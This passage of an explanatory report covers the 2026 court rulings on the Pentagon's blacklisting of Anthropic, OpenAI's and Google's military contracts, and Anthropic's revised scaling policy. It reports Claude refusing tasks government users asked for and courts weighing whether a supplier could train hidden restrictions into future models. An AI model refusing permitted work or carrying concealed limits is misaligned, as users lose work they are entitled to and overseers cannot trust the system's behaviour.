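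A secretary who uses Section 3252 must also follow a procedure that replaces the usual protections for contractors. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would do, give his reasons, and tell Congress which alternatives he had considered. He sent the committees six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for assessing AI suppliers, but nobody had amended the regulation.

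### What Anthropic lost in California, and the remedy

Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers by issuing his order without authority. She held that a president who exceeds his statutory authority doesn't automatically violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority for the order. She therefore didn't rule out a president ordering agencies to drop a supplier for a lawful reason.

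Anthropic also lost one statutory claim against five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, which had taken only interim steps to comply with Trump's order. It lost all its claims against four bodies that had done nothing to carry out the order, among them the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration.

The remedy was still broad. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), Judge Lin cancelled the designation, made her March injunction permanent and refused the government's request for a short delay. Cancelling the designation alone wouldn't have stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, so she thought an injunction was also necessary. But she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from someone else.

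### How a trained refusal became "manipulation"

The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the only court Congress allows to hear challenges to FASCSA exclusions. It concerned only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to the case history, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) reports that they said they weren't yet deciding who was right.

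The government changed its argument in this case too. It stopped claiming that Anthropic had an "operational veto" over deployed models and argued instead that the company might build hidden limits into future ones (Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*). Anthropic said the designation was "in search of a justification" and argued that the government's retreat alone made it unlawful. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas saw the change as less of a problem. He said AI would be "totally different" in three months, so the next model mattered as much as the current one (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

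Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The main question was what Congress meant by "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person must do this so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product functions.

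The majority applied this definition in three steps:

1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which shapes the product's design.
2. The training stops Claude from doing things its users ask for, which affects how the product functions.
3. The definition requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's good reasons for the training make no difference.

Anthropic objected to the third step, arguing that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress had hostile acts in mind. The majority answered that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which supports the majority's reading. Judge Katsas wrote that manipulation by Anthropic was therefore a "certainty" and not merely a risk, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI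 Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). He also wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

Because meeting the definition doesn't by itself make a product dangerous, the majority had to explain why the Pentagon could reasonably worry about Claude. The D.C. Circuit opinion cites past occasions when Claude's built-in limits stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. Judge Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when troops needed it (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

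### Why the majority saw no link to speech

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had seriously harmed the company, but it rejected the retaliation claim because it found "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion. Its reasoning, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), rests mainly on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in July 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and excluded the company only after he had definitively refused the contract term.

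Judge Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether government action is lawful. He also thought the post was mostly about the contract. In it, Hegseth called Anthropic's conduct an example of how not to do business with the Pentagon and repeated his demand for access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

### The "clean break" and the lack of notice

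FASCSA, like Section 3252, allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The Pentagon could have reviewed its systems one by one, perhaps removing Claude from weapons planning and keeping it for office work. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" because a detailed review would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. Anthropic also argued that an ordinary contract termination would have done less harm to its reputation. The judges doubted this because they thought ending the contract for the same stated security reasons would have been just as damaging, according to National Law Review.

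FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency can postpone both if national security requires urgent action. The majority held that notice afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and then gave Anthropic a fair opportunity to contest the decision. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic later argued in its petition that the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failures as harmless because an earlier response wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. On that reasoning, a hearing is unnecessary if the official is determined enough. In California, by contrast, Judge Lin had refused to assume that better information would have made no difference to Hegseth.

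### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, thought the exclusion was unlawful under the statute. At the May hearing she had called it "a spectacular overreach" but said she saw no evidence of malice.

Her dissent relied on a common rule of interpretation. When Congress lists specific things and ends with a general phrase, courts often read the phrase as covering only things of the same kind. If a sign bans "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom, nobody thinks it bans handkerchiefs. Judge Henderson therefore read "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", as covering only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

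The majority's strongest answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA after using "adversary" in the earlier law. But that change widens who can create a risk without settling what they must do to create one. An American employee could plant malicious code without being a foreign adversary. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

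Judge Henderson didn't need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated, so she neither endorsed nor rejected Judge Lin's finding. Of the four judges, one found retaliation, two found none, and Henderson didn't rule on the question.

### Where the rulings conflict

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statute cover Anthropic? | No, because it isn't an adversary that might sabotage systems | Yes, because "any person" can manipulate a product | Different statutes |
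| How far did the measures reach? | All agencies and contractors' private dealings | The Pentagon and contractors' work for it | Different measures under review |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Different readings of the evidence |
| Were milder measures available? | Hegseth never properly considered them | A clean break was reasonable | Similar requirement, different view of the record |
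| Did Anthropic need notice first? | Yes, because nothing was urgent | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly | Partly the statutes, mainly the view of urgency |

The statutory rulings can both be right because Section 3252 requires hostility, while the majority held that FASCSA doesn't. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive.

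The findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Officials may have excluded Claude from military systems because of the contract and added the wider bans to punish criticism, and the breadth of those bans supports that explanation. But Judge Lin also found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth signed it on the same day as the FASCSA designation, so it seems unlikely that criticism motivated only one of them.

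The rulings conflict largely because the courts defined the speech differently. The majority considered Anthropic's general support for AI safety, which was years old and had never led to a penalty, while Judge Lin considered its public criticism of the Pentagon in the weeks before the blacklisting. The majority's timeline is good evidence that officials weren't punishing the company for its general views. It is weaker evidence about the February criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the demand, and the penalty came a day later.

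Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, before that statement, and made it conditional on the contract term. This favours the majority, although press coverage of the dispute had already begun. Against that, Michael gave hostility in the press as a reason for the designation, which he had no need to mention if the refusal was sufficient. Most likely, the refusal triggered the penalty and anger at the publicity made it harsher. Judge Lin's test suits such a mixed motive better because it requires the government to prove what it would have done without the speech.

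The courts also described the technology differently. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic couldn't enforce its military usage policy by technical means. The majority thought the company could enforce such terms through training. Each description is accurate for a different period, because Anthropic can't change a model the Pentagon is already running but can train the next one differently. The underlying disagreement is about whether the Pentagon's testing would catch a hidden restriction. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that testing would miss one. The majority was more willing to defer to the Pentagon's prediction.

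The courts also disagreed about the past incidents. The Northern District of California order described the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a solved problem with a commercial product that nobody had adapted for government use, and the question about the military operation as one remark that led to no action. The other court's majority thought such events gave the Pentagon reason to doubt whether Claude would work when needed. The incidents are stronger evidence that a model can fail unexpectedly than that its maker would secretly disable it.

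### What the rulings mean for a supplier that restricts its model

Judge Lin's ruling protects a supplier's right to explain and defend its restrictions in public. It also prevents the government from using Section 3252 against a supplier merely for insisting on those restrictions, but it doesn't give the supplier a right to keep the contract.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the restriction itself can justify an exclusion. All major developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, so the majority's definition could cover them all. National Law Review argues that the definition could also cover software companies that can cut off customers for not paying or send out updates. The Pentagon would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that milder measures weren't available. But the majority deferred to Hegseth on both points, so these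 requirements may not protect suppliers much.

A developer might try to reduce the danger by keeping its limits in the contract and leaving the model unrestricted. This could make a failure during an operation less likely, but it would also make the limits much weaker, because the developer can't see what happens on classified systems. It might not prevent an exclusion either, since the majority worried that Anthropic could later turn a contract term into a trained refusal.

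The rulings affect the decision rule for a company under pressure by changing the chance that a penalty survives in court. A penalty is now more credible if it is confined to military work and less credible if it reaches a company's private business, although Hegseth's ban on such business stood for 27 days before Judge Lin first blocked it. Even the narrower exclusion can affect private business. Contractors must keep Claude out of their work on covered government contracts, and it isn't clear whether that includes shared systems, such as a personnel system that the whole company uses. Some contractors may find it simpler to remove Anthropic's products entirely.

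A different constitutional argument might protect the restrictions themselves. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado couldn't force a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden argues that the Pentagon's demand would have compelled expression by requiring Anthropic to create new models that would do things the company opposed. The argument depends on courts treating a model's training as expression. It would also fit an order under the Defense Production Act better than a contract offer, which a company can refuse. And since the two disputed limits were in the usage policy, the Pentagon could have argued that it only wanted Anthropic to delete some contract terms.

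### The rehearing petition and the California appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked either the same three D.C. Circuit judges or the full court to reconsider. The Vanguard USA reported that the petition raised four objections. Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

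Former officials and Catholic theologians supported the rehearing request, and a think tank aligned with Trump opposed it. The government told the court on 18 November that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept because the majority's definition covers ordinary features of commercial software.

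The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, but the other judges could adopt the alternative reading of the statute in Judge Henderson's dissent. They would then strike down the exclusion without ruling on the Pentagon's motive.

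In April, the government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary injunction in the California case. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After that ruling, National Law Review reported no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction. Unless a higher court steps in, both Judge Lin's finding of retaliation and the exclusion that two appeals judges attributed to a contract dispute will remain in force.

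## How OpenAI, Google and other suppliers answered the same demand

The courts judged the Pentagon's motives from its treatment of one company, but the Pentagon pressed several suppliers for "all lawful uses". Anthropic was the only major developer to refuse. The others accepted some version of the clause and kept different amounts of control:

| Company | Accepted | Limits known to be in the contract | Left to existing law or the company's safeguards |
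|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February 2026 | None published | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 27 February, revised 2 March | Some on surveillance, fewer on weapons | OpenAI controls its own safeguards |
| Google | 27 April | A statement of what the model "should not be used for" | Google adjusts its filters on request |
| Microsoft | Announced 1 May | None published | Unknown |
| Amazon | Announced 1 May | None published | Unknown |

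Most of the contracts are secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI began with similar agreements in July 2025, which called for each company to build prototypes for the military, brief officials on its models and join simulated exercises. By September 2026, the government had released only OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, with parts blacked out.

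### OpenAI's earlier ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version still told users not to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to make the rules clearer and to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

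The old wording would have ruled out almost any Pentagon contract. OpenAI dropped it two years before Hegseth's order, under a different president. There is no public sign that an official had threatened the company, and the prospect of government work seems to have been enough to prompt the change.

### The agreement of 27 February

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI signed a document accepting an expanded version of its 2025 agreement. A copy of that version describes national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they seldom decline requests. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says the copy was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer confirmed that the copy was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon says the phrase is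 in no active contract, but neither side has released the version it says it signed. If OpenAI's account is right, it rejected a Pentagon term three weeks before the blacklisting and wasn't punished.

OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated separately over classified work. On 23 February, a source said the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). It wasn't clear whether OpenAI would allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI accepted that condition four days later, hours after Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic.

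OpenAI published part of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It listed three red lines: the models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI had agreed to let the department use the models for "all lawful purposes" but kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model. The models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as computers aboard a drone. OpenAI staff with security clearances would be "in the loop".

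OpenAI argued that these measures protected its red lines better than a usage policy would. The argument had some merit because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov or block forbidden uses. OpenAI says it can check for itself how its models are used by running and updating classifiers, programs that screen a model's prompts and responses.

This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that a supplier might change a model's behaviour during an operation, yet according to OpenAI, the Pentagon gave it more power to do that than Anthropic ever had. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more because it had accepted that the law, not the supplier, sets the limits.

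OpenAI's post presents its staff as a safeguard, but their role is less clear than that. The contract document that The Intercept obtained describes engineers who help government employees use the system, including at the combatant commands that run military operations. A section headed "System Oversight" might also give them a checking role, but the government blacked out all of it.

### What the March revision changed

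The first text drew immediate criticism, mostly about surveillance. Altman told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. On 2 March the company published additional wording:

| Subject | First text | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
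| Autonomous weapons | The model won't "independently direct" them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model won't take over decisions that the same rules reserve for a person | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with" existing law | No intentional "domestic surveillance", "consistent with applicable laws" |
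| Purchased data | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring using "commercially acquired" personal data |
| Intelligence work | Must comply with existing law | Agencies such as the National Security Agency need a new agreement |
| Domestic policing | Only as existing law permits | No change |

OpenAI quoted the new clauses on surveillance and purchased data, but only described the Pentagon's assurance about intelligence agencies.

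The clause on purchased data matters most because agencies can lawfully buy such data, so a ban on using it for surveillance goes further than the law. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the revision "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it didn't address autonomous weapons.

Whether the new clauses bind the government depends on a few qualifying words. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the government has long treated mass surveillance as consistent with "applicable law", so the opening phrase might permit much of what the later wording appears to rule out. Tech Policy Press pointed out that "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it unclear what happens to Americans' data that turns up incidentally in a large dataset. If an analyst searched a purchased database of phone locations for a foreign agent and the results included thousands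 of Americans, the Pentagon could say it hadn't deliberately tracked any of them. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, suggested that "tracking" and "monitoring" might mean following someone over time, which would leave one-off searches unrestricted.

Despite these objections, the revision probably binds the government in the most blatant cases, though much less in incidental or one-off ones. The clause on purchased data states what the Pentagon itself "understands" the limit to prohibit, so officials would have great difficulty arguing that the contract let them use OpenAI's models to follow particular Americans through data bought from brokers. Even in such a case, OpenAI would have to notice the breach and be willing to end the contract.

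Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had agreed on the new language but had not signed it. OpenAI said in September that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines, but the full text is still unpublished.

The weapons clause is weaker. It applies only where existing rules require human control, and Pentagon policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Altman's principle was "human responsibility" for the use of force. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* noted that this is looser than the human oversight Anthropic wanted, because officials can assign responsibility after a weapon has fired.

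OpenAI also said that the contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that this claim appears to be wrong. The published wording also gives it little support. The wording cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without giving a date.

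The cloud-only rule may restrain the Pentagon more than the weapons clause does. It prevents the model from running on a weapon, though it wouldn't necessarily stop a model in the cloud from choosing the weapon's targets. In May OpenAI's tools were still not running on classified networks, so no dispute there had yet tested any of these limits.

Analysis of bulk data on Americans had reportedly been the main obstacle in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic on 27 February, yet three days later the Pentagon accepted a clause restricting it in OpenAI's revision. Officials may have thought the clause's qualifying words left them enough freedom, or they may have objected less to the restriction than to Anthropic's insistence on it. Michael's "very close" email to Amodei came two days after OpenAI's revision, which suggests the Pentagon had by then found wording it could accept from either company.

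### Employees and users push the other way

Employees had tried to stop their companies from accepting the demand. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. It had just over 200 signatures on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later approached 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote separately to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, The Decoder reported. Some employees of the two companies filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

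OpenAI signed anyway, and users on X and Reddit responded by promoting a "delete ChatGPT" campaign. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent in the days after the announcement, while Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

The 300 per cent rise in uninstalls may make the boycott sound larger than it was, because the percentage doesn't show how many people normally uninstall the app. If one user in 1,000 does so on an ordinary day (an invented figure), a 300 per cent rise makes it four in 1,000. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users at the time, according to the Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*. There is no reliable count of how many people joined the boycott or how many came back.

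The backlash probably changed the contract. Within three days, OpenAI revised its terms on the subject critics had complained about most, but left the weapons clause, which had attracted less attention, unchanged. Altman admitted that the deal had looked bad. The evidence doesn't show how much of the change was due to users and how much to employees, some of whom criticised the deal publicly.

Google's employees had less success. On 27 April more than 580 of them signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, and Google signed its deal the same day. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven in 2018 told Nolan that layoffs had since weakened staff and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists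 they once used to organise. Many employees reportedly didn't know about the deal. The deal also received much less public attention than OpenAI's, so Google had less reason to fear losing customers.

### Google's looser terms

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the terms of Google's contract with the Pentagon, citing a source familiar with it. The contract extends an agreement from November 2025 and allows use for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, it says the model "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Bullock said this wording marks such uses as unwelcome but wouldn't make them a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, said "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each strike (The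 Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*).

Two other clauses further weaken Google's position by denying it any right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and committing it to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. OpenAI had conceded the broad permission but kept control of its safeguards, whereas Google appears to have conceded both. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

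A Google spokesperson said the company still agreed that AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or for weapons without appropriate oversight (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Google has accepted "all lawful uses" for its general model, but some evidence suggests it still turns down certain weapons work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

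The comparison with OpenAI is provisional. Bullock noted that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the assurances in the published part.

### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard before OpenAI did and has published no terms. None of the xAI or Google documents released to The Intercept has an oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government hadn't yet handed over their classified agreements, so such a section may exist.

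On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with a group that included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia. The updated list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including Musk's SpaceX instead of xAI. All eight accepted "lawful operational use". Amazon said only that it looked forward to continuing its support for the military, and Microsoft declined to comment. Both had done classified work for years. SecurityWeek's *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI* reported that it wasn't clear whether the new agreements changed much for them.

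The Washington Post reviewed part of one company's contract, in which the Pentagon agreed to follow existing domestic surveillance laws and a Biden-era policy on human oversight of weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top AI companies agree to work with Pentagon on secret data* (2026)). A source told the Associated Press that one company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Neither report named the company. A promise to follow existing policy does little to constrain the Pentagon, especially if it can change the policy.

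Nvidia conceded the most of any company whose terms have leaked. ThePrint's *Tech firms including Microsoft & Amazon hand Pentagon more control* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to impose no restrictions beyond those in American law and to support the development of autonomous weapons.

### Did punishing Anthropic move the others?

If the punishment moved Anthropic's rivals, we would expect them to have resisted the clause before 27 February and accepted it soon afterwards. xAI doesn't fit this pattern because it had agreed before that date. The earlier threats against Anthropic might have influenced xAI, but there is no report that it ever resisted.

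OpenAI fits much better, having gone from "not close" to a signed deal in four days. But the Pentagon had contacted OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency" because it expected to lose Claude, and a buyer in a hurry tends to offer better terms. OpenAI won control of its safeguards and, within days, a restriction on purchased data. A supplier acting mainly out of fear would probably have got less. Still, Altman said he was trying to "avoid a much worse outcome", so worry about the government's next step may have played some part.

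Google signed two months after the blacklisting. By then Judge Lin had suspended one of the two designations, although the FASCSA exclusion remained. As Nolan observed, Google could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks, and Anthropic's experience strengthened that argument. But Google had been negotiating over classified work before the blacklisting, and on 23 February The New York Times described it as "close" to a deal.

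Both companies had also become more willing to do military work well before 2026. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in 2024, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Defence officials had been asking suppliers for broader terms since the autumn of 2025, so some of these agreements might have happened even if there had been no dispute.

Commercial rivalry explains much of the timing. Claude's removal from the military's classified systems created an opening for other suppliers. Michael told CNBC that when one partner didn't want to work on the Pentagon's terms, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers". The payoff table in the section on economic theory shows why a rival would accept the Pentagon's terms in that situation even if it feared no penalty. Ending Anthropic's contract without designating the company a supply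 chain risk would have created the same opening, so the rivals' speed is weak evidence that the designation influenced them.

The companies also disagreed about what the law already prohibited. OpenAI said that the Pentagon clearly considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If OpenAI believed this, it gave up little by accepting "all lawful uses". Anthropic thought the law permitted a great deal of surveillance, so the same terms would have required a much larger concession from it. But this difference can't fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the company wouldn't have needed to add a clause on purchased data if existing law had settled the matter.

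The OpenAI, Google and Nvidia deals fit the theory that later signers get worse terms. OpenAI kept more control in February and March than Google did in April, and Nvidia kept almost none in May. But xAI signed first and isn't known to have won any concessions. Nvidia also makes open models, which others can run and modify themselves, so it may never have wanted much control over their use.

Anthropic's removal probably sped up OpenAI's deal, mainly because the Pentagon then needed a replacement. There is much less evidence that fear of a designation made any supplier accept terms it would otherwise have refused. The emails between OpenAI and the Pentagon from 23 to 27 February might settle the question, but OpenAI never sued over its deal, so its emails haven't come out in court as Anthropic's did.

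## Changes in written safety policies, and audits of whether promises are kept

Most of the Pentagon's contracts are secret, but developers publish their safety policies, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a period of pressure. The most disputed change is Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, because the new version came out on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei.

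### The pause commitment Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need if it reached them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

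If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it promised to respond in stages:

1. It would use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network.
2. If those measures weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete the weights.
3. If a new model in training became as capable as the one that needed protection, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

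By 2026 the third promise mattered mainly for future models, because Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. A model that could dramatically speed up AI development would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by governments. Anthropic had never fully defined that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise applies when several companies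 have similarly capable models and one of them is careless.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for the most capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
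| Reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No commitment | A significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |

GovAI found that the rewrite lowered none of Anthropic's existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second version, which took effect in October 2024.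 That was three weeks before Trump won the presidential election, so his administration's hostility to regulation can't explain the change.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that safety depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't yet arisen.

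Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this argument, since a company that slows down alone can earn lower profits. But Anthropic also claimed that the public would be worse off. That is true only if two things hold, both of which Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing: that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and that its presence at the frontier makes enough difference to outweigh the risk it adds.

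Anthropic used biology to illustrate the ambiguity of its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends. Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act by showing that a model had crossed a threshold, and ambiguous results were little use for that.

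Anthropic cited protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers as an example of a safeguard that one company might be unable to build alone. RAND, a research institute, had described that level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Washington's opposition to regulation made both problems worse, because the old policy had relied on governments eventually requiring the same safeguards of everyone.

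### Did the Pentagon dispute cause the rewrite?

Some news outlets connected the two events. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed the change in the context of the Pentagon's pressure campaign. In CNN's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco first wrote that it wasn't clear whether the change was related to the Hegseth meeting, then added in an update that a source familiar with the matter called the change "separate and unrelated". Gizmodo reported that Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal the same thing. These denials are weak evidence, as is any company's account of its own motives.

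Anthropic could not have written the 19-page policy in response to a meeting held the day it was published, especially as the board had to approve it. The company also published its first Risk Report and a roadmap of safety goals with the policy.

But the meeting came late in the dispute, after months of negotiations that had begun in the autumn of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's influence on the drafting can be ruled out only if the work started before those talks, and it apparently did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that he began pushing for it in February 2025, more than six months earlier.

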